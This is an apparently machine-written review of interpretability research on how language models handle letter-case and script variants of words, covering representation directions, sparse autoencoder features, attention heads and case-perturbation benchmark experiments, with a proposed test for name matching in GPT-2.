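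Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why training would produce such directions. Applied to case, the argument is roughly that at the start of a sentence, nearly every lower-case word should get a probability close to zero compared with its capitalised form. By the equation above, this requires a large dot product between the hidden state and the difference for each pair. Because the same hidden states are involved for "always", "now" and every other word, training pushes all the differences the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the task, with the hidden states fixed, the differences converge on one direction.

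In their simulations with three to seven artificial concepts, the differences for each concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. They then reused the 27 sets of word pairs, including the case pairs, to test Llama-2. Differences within a set were only partly aligned, though more so than differences from separate sets, which were almost perpendicular. This partial alignment fits the uneven success of the shared "capitalised" vector in the training experiments.

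Both words in a pair must be single tokens, which rules out many words in full capitals. Dillitzer and colleagues show that Llama-3's tokeniser keeps "running" and "Running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Gemma-3's also splits "RUNNING", while Gemma-2's keeps all three whole. The direction that Park and colleagues found therefore represents an initial capital on common words, and "ALWAYS" might lie further along it or somewhere else. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also raises the problem that one pair of tokens can differ in several concepts at once. "Always" is capitalised and also typically starts a sentence, so 34 pairs of this kind cannot separate the two concepts.

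Park and colleagues also examined only the model's last step. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) provides some evidence from inside the network. It took the vector that an MLP added while a model capitalised a word in one prompt, and inserted this vector into the processing of other prompts. The capitalised form became much more likely in those prompts too, even when nothing in them called for capitals.

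*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) is the closest recent test, though it separates meaning from form more generally and did not test case variants specifically. It built on the finding that some attention heads copy a word's meaning and others copy the literal token. Feucht and colleagues used the weights of each group to filter the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, keeping the part that those heads read. With the meaning filter, arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unfiltered hidden states. The form filter supported sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing. These results suggest that comparisons of whole hidden states will tend to understate how much two variants share, because hidden states mix form and meaning.

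Real models also lack the toy model's symmetry between cases. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) examined two search models, based on BERT and DistilBERT, that represent a query as a set of weighted vocabulary entries. Capitalised input tokens activated lower-case entries more often than capitalised entries, but only about 0.2% of lower-case input tokens activated capitalised entries. Most of the queries were lower-case, so the imbalance may partly reflect the data.

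### Features for the name "John"

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from among many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and it fires when it contributes to the sum. If a model treats "John" and "JOHN" as the same name, we might expect one "John" feature to fire on both, perhaps alongside a separate feature for capitals.

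Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, has an entry for "John" in the small version of GPT-2. The feature belongs to a set of 24,576 that describe the vectors entering the first layer. The entry lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises most, and the six written forms of the name take the top six places:

| Written form | Score with a leading space | Score without one |
|---|---|---|
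| John | 3.13 | 2.76 |
| JOHN | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| john | 1.89 | 2.03 |

The next highest scores after the six forms are 1.68 for " Johns" and 1.61 for " George", followed by two other men's names. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, and no layer has processed the vectors at this point. The list therefore roughly shows which token embeddings point along the feature's direction, and all six forms do so more than any other token in the vocabulary.

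The result is less impressive against the baseline of the other names. " john" scores only 0.28 more than " George", but 1.24 less than " John". The direction seems to combine this particular name with a more general property, something like being an English man's first name, and the less common spellings score only slightly higher than the other names. The scores also depend on the length of each token's vector, so they are not cosines.

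The list doesn't show whether the feature fires on all six forms. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to determine when a feature is active and another to determine what the feature contributes, and the list reflects only the second. Neuronpedia's entry also includes no texts on which the feature fired. Running GPT-2 on the six forms and recording the feature's activity would settle the question.

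Further into the network, "John" features promote tokens that could follow the name. Neuronpedia lists "athan", " Doe", " Hancock" and " Cena" among the top tokens for one such feature at layer 6, and its list for a layer 8 feature is similar. Neither list includes case variants of "John". Both features make the upper-case fragments "MENTS" and "PDATE" less likely, which may be a hint that the features represent the name in its ordinary spelling. Neuronpedia also has a layer 5 feature with a machine-written label describing "John" in political contexts. A model's treatment of one name can therefore be spread over several features, some of them narrower than the name itself.

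### The same sentence in two scripts

Counting the features that two variants share avoids having to find the right feature. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) applied this method to Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed mapping converts one alphabet into the other without changing the meaning, but the tokens are entirely different. This makes Serbian a more extreme test than letter case, where variants often share some tokens.

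Karne wrote 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence exists in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, for a total of 270. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and, at three or four layers in each model, used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to decompose the hidden state at the last token of the sentence.

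The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for at least one:

J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

Averaged over all models and layers, the results were:

| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | about 0.54 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
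| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If each sentence activated 100 features, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that about 73 were active in both scripts. Unrelated sentences would share about 44. The model's internal state therefore depends heavily on what the sentence says, though roughly a quarter of the active features change with the script.

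Those changes don't seem to be a simple label for "Cyrillic". If many features marked the script, unrelated sentences would overlap more when they shared a script, but the average overlap is about 0.28 whether they do or not. This comparison is rough because the same-script average includes English. The differing features may reflect particular tokens, or small differences in how well the model captured each version's meaning.

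Karne considered whether the models had seen the same sentences in both scripts during training. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other are unlikely to have appeared together, yet their overlap of 0.47 is still far above the baseline. Memorised pairs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Karne also concludes that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. The averages alone support this only weakly. The difference between 0.58 and 0.54 amounts to about three features in a hundred, comes from 30 sentences, and depends on how freely Karne reworded them. The largest model gives stronger support, because the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.44 above unrelated sentences, while paraphrases scored only 0.28 to 0.29 above them.

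Model size made a large difference:

| Sentences compared | 270 million parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | about 0.42 | about 0.21 |
| Gap | about 0.08 | about 0.44 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 understates the change, because the baseline similarity between unrelated sentences fell by even more. In the smallest model, two versions of a sentence scored 0.50, hardly more than two unrelated sentences. However, each model has its own autoencoders, with the same number of features regardless of model size, so some of the trend could come from how finely the autoencoders divide up each model's hidden states.

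The study covers one language, one model family and one autoencoder configuration. It also looks only at the last position, where the model has processed the whole sentence, so it does not show how similar the vectors are at each word. If a sentence ends in a full stop, the last token may be the same in both scripts. That would also raise the overlap for unrelated sentences, so it cannot explain the gap.

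Serbian is probably also a favourable case. Karne notes that people use the two scripts about equally often, so both versions of a common word should get plenty of training. "JOHN", however, is much rarer than "John", and in the training experiments the rarer form limited how similar two vectors became. The overlap is also only a correlation, and the model might process both versions through other features. Karne did not test this by switching off the shared features or swapping them between scripts, but suggests doing so as the next step.

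## What attention patterns show about variants of a name

Comparing vectors can show that the representations of "John" and "JOHN" have something in common, but not whether any part of the model uses it. Attention heads are a good place to look, since many of them match the current token with earlier ones. Suppose a letter mentions "John" in its first line and "JOHN" further down. If some head matches names regardless of case, its attention pattern should show it attending to "John" when the model reaches "JOHN".

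### How a head matches and what it copies

A head computes three vectors from the hidden state x at each position. The query is what the head matches at the current position, the key is what it matches at the positions it might read from, and the value is the information it would copy from there. Each is the hidden state multiplied by a learned matrix:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x.

The score for reading from position j while at position i is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ. The head exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives the attention weights:

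Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ).

(Real models also divide each score by a constant, which doesn't matter here.) The head adds up the values in these proportions, and a fourth matrix, W_O, transforms the sum. Elhage and colleagues call the matching half the query-key circuit and the copying half the output-value circuit. The two halves have separate matrices, so one can ignore case while the other depends on it.

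The toy vectors from the previous section show how much the choice of matrices matters. John is (1,0,0), JOHN is (1,0,1), Mary is (0,1,0) and MARY is (0,1,1), where the first two coordinates encode the name and the third encodes upper case. Let the model be at JOHN, with John, MARY and Mary earlier in the text. One head matches only the two identity coordinates and multiplies the match by 4. Its score for John is 4 and its scores for MARY and Mary are 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, John gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1) = 0.965 of the attention. Two other heads match case alone, or identity and case together:

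| What the head matches (weight 4) | John | MARY | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Case only | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| Identity and case | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |

The first head treats John as nearly a perfect match for JOHN. The second treats John as no better a match than Mary. The third divides its attention equally between the same name in another case and another name in the same case. All three operate on the same vectors, in which John and JOHN have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so we can't predict how a head will treat the pair from that number alone. Whether two variants are treated alike may vary with every head, so it makes sense to ask about a particular head rather than about attention in general.

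A head's output depends on its values as well as its attention pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show what information the head copies. If the values contain only identity, the first head copies 0.965 of "John" and 0.035 of "Mary" into the current position. If they contain only case, the same head with the same pattern copies 0.018 of "upper case", which effectively records that the earlier mention was in ordinary letters.

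In a real model, attention heads usually don't match raw embeddings. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, deleted each token's original embedding from GPT-2 small's hidden states just after the first MLP had added its output. The model's average surprisal fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later heads in that model apparently rely on the first MLP's version of the token. Schäfer and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.4 between the embeddings of natural pairs in their own small models, but this may be a poor guide to how well two variants match by the time a head compares them.

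### Heads that look for exact repeats

Two kinds of head are obvious candidates for matching variants, because their main job is to find an earlier occurrence of the current word.

Duplicate-token heads read from a previous copy of the current token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while working out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", and the model prefers it to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Roughly, the model does this in three steps:

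1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads read from the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat, mainly by noting where the first one was.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this record and steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads, the name movers, reads from the remaining name and raises its score.

Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens, written the same way each time. They confirmed that the duplicate-token heads also find repeats in sequences of random tokens, but did not have time to examine how the heads' matching weights treat different tokens. McDougall and colleagues later examined these weights for one duplicate-token head in the fourth layer and found that they favour matching a token with itself. They did not report how high "JOHN" ranks as a match for "John", but anyone could compute this because GPT-2's weights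 are public.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, two of the twelve heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. One spreads its attention fairly evenly over all the copies, and the other attends only to nearby ones. A third head also attends more to copies, but spreads the rest of its attention fairly evenly over the other tokens. First-layer heads receive only each token's own embedding and position, so any match they made between "John" and "JOHN" would have to come from similarity already in the embeddings.

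Induction heads continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "John Smith" and later "John", an induction head attends from the second "John" to "Smith" and raises the score of "Smith" as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at the position of "Smith" that the token before it was "John". The induction head attends to "Smith" because its query at the second "John" matches that record.

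Variants of a name make induction harder. If a text contains "John Smith" and later "JOHN", the next word should be "SMITH". To predict it, an induction head would have to ignore case when matching "JOHN" with "John", and the model would then have to convert "Smith" into capitals. A head that matched across case but copied literally would promote "Smith" instead.

The usual test for induction heads can't detect whether a head links variants of a name. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which feeds the model 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measures a head's average attention to the token after the earlier copy. It counts a head as an induction head if this score exceeds 0.3. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the head to copy what it reads, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct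 pass both tests. Random tokens rule out explanations based on meaning, but every repeat is exact, so a head gets no credit for linking "JOHN" to "John".

The same limitation affects a much larger survey. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B read from at 102,400 positions in passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, which are tokens, such as the start of the text, that a head can attend to when it has nothing to copy. Of the remainder, only 1.5% went to earlier occurrences of the current token and 3.4% to the positions that an induction head would read from. Both categories require identical tokens. If a head had read from "John" while at "JOHN", the survey would have counted this as local reading or, beyond 64 tokens, as reading "far content", which received 18.4% of the remainder.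 The results are therefore compatible with considerable variant matching but provide no evidence of it.

Oskin's results also show how variants could match without any tolerance for variation. A token got 1.72 times the usual attention for its distance if it was identical to the current one, and 3.80 times if the tokens before them matched as well. In GPT-2's tokeniser, " Farther" and "Farther" begin with different tokens but both end in "art" and "her". A head that responds only to exact repeats would therefore attend strongly from one "her" to the other, and an observer could easily mistake this for recognition of the word.

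### Matches without an exact repeat

The clearest example of a head copying a name across different tokenisations comes from transformers that Elhage and colleagues trained with a single layer of attention and no MLPs. They looked for large entries in the heads' weights and found that some heads partly specialised in words that are one token after a space but two tokens without one. At the fragment "R", the matching half of such a head makes it read from an earlier " Ralph", and the copying half raises the score of "alph", which completes the name.

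Here the model copies between forms with no token in common, but this need not involve a general representation of the name. A one-layer model stores such behaviour as associations among three particular tokens. The association of "R" and "alph" with " Ralph" doesn't help it with another name unless training has also produced the associations for that name. The two forms also differ only in the leading space, and the capital letter is unchanged.

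A head in GPT-2 small's second layer provides better evidence about case, because it pays little attention to the current token or to earlier copies of it. It attends instead to other words of the same kind, such as "dog" and "horse" from "cat", or "Tuesday" and "Friday" from "Monday". When the head's scores for the whole vocabulary are computed directly from its weights, the best matches for "red" include "Green", "green", "GREEN", "Blue" and "blue", but not "red", "Red" or "RED". Likewise, "east" does not attend to "East".

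So the head groups the forms of "green" together as good matches for "red", and it groups the forms of "red" together as matches to avoid. That is a kind of invariance to case in both directions. The mechanism is visible in the matrix W that determines the head's scores. For a vector x compared with itself, the score is

xᵀWx = Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ·x)²,

where the pᵢ are fixed directions and each λᵢ is a positive or negative number that says how a match along that direction counts. (Only the symmetric part of W matters for this sum.) In this head, 33 of the 64 numbers are negative, so a strong match along those directions lowers the score. Shrinking the negative numbers makes the head attend more to repeats of the same token, while its grouping by category survives.

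The toy model can reproduce the effect if we add a coordinate for "is a name" with a weight of 4 and give identity a weight of −4. At JOHN, MARY and Mary each score 4, while John scores 4 − 4 = 0, the same as an unrelated word such as "table". If the text contains one of each, MARY and Mary each get 0.491 of the attention, and John and "table" each get 0.009. The head gives John almost no attention because it matches on identity, so low attention between two variants can be a sign that a head treats them as the same word.

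The head's scores depend almost entirely on the token embeddings and the first MLP, so this invariance arises very early in the model. This result covers only one head in a small model from 2019, and the evidence for case invariance comes from a few words, not a systematic count of variants.

McDougall and colleagues counted variants systematically, but mostly in the output of an attention head rather than in its attention pattern. The head, in GPT-2 small's eleventh layer, mainly prevents unwarranted repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

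In 42% of the cases with substantial attention, the token the head read from was among the ten it suppressed most, but not first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a related form of the same word. It might differ in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, share the same root, or complete a fragment. In one text, the head read from "VR" and most strongly suppressed " VR", with a leading space. This is good evidence that the copying half of the head generalises across written forms. The 90% covers all five kinds of relation together, so it is unclear how much of this evidence concerns case.

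McDougall and colleagues tested the matching half by replacing the head's attention with a simplified version, in which the score for an earlier token depended only on how strongly the model was predicting that exact token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. A second version, which also used predictions of related forms and added a learned scale and offset for each token, preserved 61%. The improvement is consistent with the head matching variants, but the second version changed two things at once, so the related forms may account for only part of it.

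Researchers call an induction head "fuzzy" if it continues a pattern whose earlier instance only resembles the current one. If the prompt contains A* B* and later A, where A* is similar to A, the head promotes something like B*. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that large, widely used models rely on fuzzy induction when they learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

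*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined such heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, when the model reached the end of "gleam", one head read from the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break. The two words are different but rhyme. The paper broke the head's attention score down into pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The copying half of the head did nothing unusual, since it promoted the same token it read.

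Other heads matched a word with its translation or its opposite, matched "aunt" with "uncle", or matched the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers tended to copy literally, and the fuzzier ones were in the middle layers. The usual induction score counts only identical tokens, so it doesn't measure fuzzy matching.

Luger and colleagues don't list case variants among their examples of what these heads match. The heads can match on properties that tokens share, and matching "JOHN" with "John" seems easier than matching a word with its opposite. But each head matches only the properties that its own weights pick out, so a head that matches rhymes won't necessarily match names. If fuzzy heads generally combine loose matching with literal copying, they would match "JOHN" with "John" and copy "Smith", and some other component would have to convert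 it to "SMITH". The direction that Park and colleagues used to change "king" to "King" in Llama-2 suggests that models could make such a conversion separately.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

An attention weight of 0.9 from "JOHN" to an earlier "John" would not prove that the model used the earlier name. Critics have long objected to treating attention weights as a measure of how much each word matters to the output, and later analyses of individual attention heads give several reasons to agree.

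Equal attention to a name can have opposite effects. In the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two other heads also attend to the name they act on but lower its score. Someone who saw only the attention patterns would think both groups were heads that find "Mary".

A token's position may also contain information from elsewhere in the text, so the token alone may not explain why a head attends to it. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had read the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the position of "a". The later head responds to places that do not belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia",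 its attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

Heads can also put high attention weight on tokens from which they copy almost nothing, as with the attention sinks in Mistral-7B. Elhage and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which indicates how much information the head moves. But this does not show whether later layers use the information. Later experiments on detokenisation found, for example, that when a model assembles a word from its pieces, the signal is in the value vectors, not the attention pattern.

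A model may not need a particular attention head, even if that head uses the information it attends to. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

The reply is that attention patterns help researchers find candidates, which they can then test by intervention. Elhage and colleagues accept that attention is misleading when heads build on one another's output, but argue that the pattern of a head acting alone is easy to interpret. An induction head illustrates both points. Its own pattern shows quite clearly which earlier token it predicts will recur, but the pattern of the previous-token head it depends on shows only that this head attends one token back, not why that matters.

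Labels such as "duplicate-token head" also fit some heads much better than others. In Oskin's survey, the largest category accounted for only 23% of the median head's attention, after excluding attention sinks.

Many heads do several things at once, so one pattern in one text is weak evidence of a head's general role.

Attention between two variants is weak evidence that a model matches them, and a lack of attention is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained auxiliary networks to describe what the attention layers of an 18-layer model do. The description usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy if each behaviour had to belong to a single head. They take this as evidence that models spread one behaviour across several heads. A model might therefore match "JOHN" with "John" through small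 contributions from many heads, none of which would stand out. Jermyn and colleagues also consider explaining why a head attends where it does to be the main unsolved problem in this area.

### How to test a name in two cases

No published study seems to have measured how individual attention heads respond when a name recurs in a different case. The methods for such a study exist, and GPT-2 small would be a convenient model to start with because all six common forms of "John" are single tokens in its vocabulary.

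Each prompt would contain three earlier names and then the name under test, as in the toy example: "John", "MARY" and "Mary", followed later by "JOHN". Two scores per head would separate the effects of identity and case:

identity score = A(JOHN→John) − A(JOHN→Mary)

case score = A(JOHN→MARY) − A(JOHN→Mary)

The toy head that matches only identity gets 0.947 and 0, the one that matches only case gets 0 and 0.947, and the one that matches both gets 0.486 on each. To see how complete the invariance is, one would also replace the earlier "John" with "JOHN" and measure the attention to this exact repeat. If a head's attention exceeds the baseline by 0.8 for an exact repeat and by 0.6 for the variant, it keeps three quarters of its response when the case changes.

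Several controls are necessary:

- **Position.** Heads often favour nearby tokens, so each earlier name should appear equally often in each place.
- **Direction.** The test should also run from "John" back to "JOHN". Capitals can attract attention by themselves, as Dillitzer and colleagues found, which could look like a match.
- **Token count.** The main test should use only names that are one token in both cases. For longer names, the forms should share no pieces, or exact matching could produce the result.
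- **Selection.** Among hundreds of heads, a few will score well by chance. Researchers should choose heads using half of the names and report their scores on the other half.

The causal check could adapt Wang and colleagues' sentences. In "When Mary and John went to the store, JOHN gave a drink to", a model that connects the two forms should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A control sentence would replace "JOHN" with a third capitalised name that has the same number of tokens. Neither earlier name is then repeated, so the difference between their probabilities should be much smaller.

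Activation patching would then replace a candidate head's output at "JOHN" in the test sentence with its output at the third name in the control sentence. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks towards its level in the control, the head helps to connect "JOHN" with "John". If nothing changes, either the model does not use what the head copied or other heads compensate. Patching several candidate heads together would help to distinguish these possibilities. Patching from the test sentence into the control would show whether the heads are sufficient to create the preference.

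Varying the distance between the two names would also be useful. Oskin hid facts in long documents and asked Mistral-7B about them. When the question repeated the key word exactly, the model answered correctly about nine times in ten, even from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the thing, without sharing a content word with the fact, the model did as well or better at 1,000 tokens but almost always failed at 32,000. "JOHN" falls between these two cases because it is a different token from "John" but still the same name. If a question about "JOHN" could still retrieve a fact about "John" from 32,000 tokens away, the model's long-range matching would have to depend on more than identical tokens.

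## Experiments that change only the letter case

If a model were fully invariant to letter case, it would distribute its attention the same way and give the same answers whether a word in its prompt read "shark" or "SHARK". Dillitzer and colleagues tested this by changing only the letter case in benchmark questions. Their results are the main evidence against full invariance. The study covers seven language models that answer directly, two that reason at length first, and four vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

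### Marking the answer

The text questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice questions on school science, and in SQuADv2 the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. In each prompt, the researchers located the correct answer, which they call the target, and gave it one case pattern and the rest of the prompt another. They used fifteen combinations of upper case, lower case, title case, alternating case (as in "sHaRk") and the original case.

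For each scheme, they measured the share of the model's attention that went to the target before any output was written, and how often the model answered correctly. With ordinary capitalisation, about 4.2% of the attention in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went to the target. The table shows changes from ordinary capitalisation in percentage points, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Case of the answer | Case of everything else | Attention to the answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
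|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Lower | +2.8 | −2.60 | −13.96 |
| Alternating | Upper | +2.4 | −2.88 | −8.69 |
| Upper | Lower | +2.1 | +1.85 | +8.91 |
| Upper | Alternating | +1.6 | +0.45 | +3.95 |
| Upper | Upper | +1.2 | +0.79 | +0.33 |
| Lower | Upper | +0.3 | −1.30 | −0.42 |
| Lower | Lower | +0.1 | −0.24 | +0.23 |

Alternating case increased attention to the answer by about two thirds, and upper case by about half. Most of the schemes that put the answer in neither of these cases, including those that used title case, changed attention by less than 0.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest accuracy gain of any model, 8.95 points, when the answer was in capitals and the rest of the prompt was unchanged. It also had the largest loss, 13.96 points in alternating case, mostly because its ARC score fell from 72.7% to 41.9%.

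Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The reported percentages imply about 1,200 questions from MMLU-Pro but fewer than 120 from each of the other benchmarks, so one ARC question changes the score by 0.85 percentage points. With a capitalised answer and lower-case context, Qwen2.5-7B answered exactly one more ARC question correctly. Llama's changes are far too large to be this kind of noise.

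### Do the capitals give the answer away?

When only the correct option is in capitals, someone who knows nothing about the subject could score full marks by always choosing the capitalised option. The researchers deliberately used the known answers so that wrong guesses about which words mattered would not obscure the effect of case. They present the effect as a property of models, not as a way to improve them.

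The models probably used the capitals as a clue. When the answer was capitalised and the context was in lower case, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 29.6% to 44.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 72.7% to 83.8% on ARC. It rose by less than a point on SQuADv2, which has no list of options.

This makes the gains almost useless as a measure of better question answering, but they still count against full invariance. A model that could not tell "SHARK" from "shark" could not use the clue, so the 15-point gain on MMLU-Pro is good evidence that case information affects the model's choice.

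The models also did more than pick the odd one out. Capitals seem to count in an option's favour in a way that other differences do not. An answer in lower case stands out when everything else is in capitals, yet accuracy fell slightly in both models in the table. Accuracy fell a lot when the answer stood out because it was in alternating case.

None of the fifteen schemes includes the obvious control, which is to mark a wrong option. If capitals on a wrong option made the model choose it more often, that would confirm they work as a recommendation. The same control would help to explain why alternating case does harm. Dillitzer and colleagues think alternating case stops the model from extracting the word's meaning, but a model might also recognise the word and avoid the option because it is written strangely.

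### More tokens for the same word

Unusual case also splits words into more tokens. In Qwen2.5's tokeniser, "running" is one token, "RUNNING" is two and "RuNnInG" is five. This splitting can raise the measured attention by itself, because the researchers added up the attention on all of the target's tokens. If "running" gets 4% of the attention as one token and the two tokens of "RUNNING" get 2.5% each, the total rises to 5% even though each token gets less. Alternating case usually produces the most tokens, and it also produced the largest rise in attention.

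The first of the researchers' several replies is weak. They compare alternating-case answers in an upper-case context, which lengthened the prompt by 10.8%, and a lower-case one, which lengthened it by 4.4%. Attention to the answer rose by similar amounts in both, so they conclude that the number of tokens does not drive attention. But the answer has the same tokens in both contexts, so the comparison can't show what happens when the answer is split into more tokens.

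They also examined a subset of short sentences in which, they write, changing the case altered neither the number of tokens nor the tokens themselves. Attention to the target still rose by 2.35 points in alternating case and 0.54 in upper case. Their description of the tokens can't be literally correct, because identical tokens produce identical attention. If they kept only the number of tokens constant, this is their best evidence that case has an effect apart from splitting. The small upper-case figure would also suggest that splitting contributes to the larger rise on the benchmarks, although short sentences and long prompts are not directly comparable.

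Their most general reply is that the effect holds across tokenisers. Average attention to the target rose in all three tokeniser families they tested, including in Gemma-2, which keeps "RUNNING" whole. The size of the effect also does not closely follow the number of pieces. On MMLU-Pro, putting the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case increased attention to the answer by about 85% in Mistral-7B, which splits "RUNNING" into three pieces, by about 38% in Gemma-2, and by only about 8% in Gemma-3-1B, which splits it into two.

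The benchmark results contain a better control, because an upper-case answer has the same tokens whether the rest of the prompt is in lower case or in capitals. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the context. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer 3.7% of its attention in ordinary case, 5.0% when the answer was in capitals and the rest in lower case, and 3.9% when everything was in capitals. Capitals lengthen the context, which leaves a smaller share for the answer, but the prompts were only about 6% longer on average, too little to explain a fall of more than a fifth. On this benchmark, the model responds mainly to the contrast in case.

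On SQuADv2, however, putting the whole text in capitals raised the answer's share of attention from 2.9% to 5.5%, and adding contrast raised it only to 5.6%. Splitting may matter more here, since answers taken from a passage are often names, which tend to split into more tokens in capitals. But on the English part of XQuAD, another reading-comprehension benchmark, putting everything in capitals raised the same model's attention to the answer by only 0.06 points. The 1.2-point average for all-capitals text in the table comes mostly from SQuADv2, so it probably doesn't reflect a general effect of capitals.

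All of these figures are averages over many attention heads. The paper's formal definition takes the mean over all layers and heads, while the appendix on measurement describes an average over the final layer only. Either average can hide large differences between heads. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, alternating case raised attention to the target by 2.8 points on average, but one head's attention rose by 18.9 points. A few heads may account for much of the response to case, and the averages do not show what those heads copy.

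### Reasoning models and images

For the two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, attention shifted by at most about 0.2 points and accuracy hardly changed. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that thinking before answering makes models less sensitive to superficial features such as case, but their figures give little support to this.

With the original letter case, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 3.7% on MMLU-Pro and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.3%. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the first model, reports 74.0% on the same benchmark when the model may write up to 32,768 tokens. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports between 80% and 85% for gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The most likely explanation for the low scores is that the test cut the models off before they finished reasoning, or failed to find the answer in their output. Accuracy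 this close to zero can hardly fall, so the lack of change is uninformative.

The attention figures have a similar problem. The researchers measured attention before the model had produced any output, so thinking could not have reduced it. Both models also gave the answer very little attention to begin with, so any change in percentage points is small. On ARC, alternating case raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the answer from 0.6% to 1.0%. Allowing for rounding, that is about the same proportional increase as in Qwen2.5-7B, where attention rose from 6.1% to 10.4%.

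Changing the case of an object's name in the text prompt, while leaving the image alone, reduced the vision-language models' attention to the image by 12.4% on average. The part of the image showing the object received a larger share of the remaining attention. This increase varied a lot between models, and some of it is arithmetic, since a region's share can grow just because the total shrinks.

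### Attention and accuracy come apart

Alternating case drew the most attention to the correct answer and reduced accuracy the most. Dillitzer and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy partly to competition, since extra attention to the answer leaves less for the rest of the text. On average, though, Qwen2.5-7B's attention to the rest of the text fell only from about 96% to 93%. Upper case reduced it by nearly as much but improved accuracy.

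A more plausible explanation is that the model has trouble reassembling a word from fragments like "Ru", "N" and "n". The researchers compared hidden states at layer 24 with those for the original text and found an average cosine similarity of 0.50 for upper-case targets and 0.34 for alternating-case ones. This gives the explanation some support, but there is no baseline from unrelated words. It is also unclear how to pair tokens when one version of a word has more of them than the other.

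A test on programming problems shows even more clearly that accuracy can rise with little change in attention. Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of the problems in their original form and 17.0% when the whole prompt was in lower case, although attention to the target barely changed. It also solved 17.0% with the target in capitals, which did increase attention to it.

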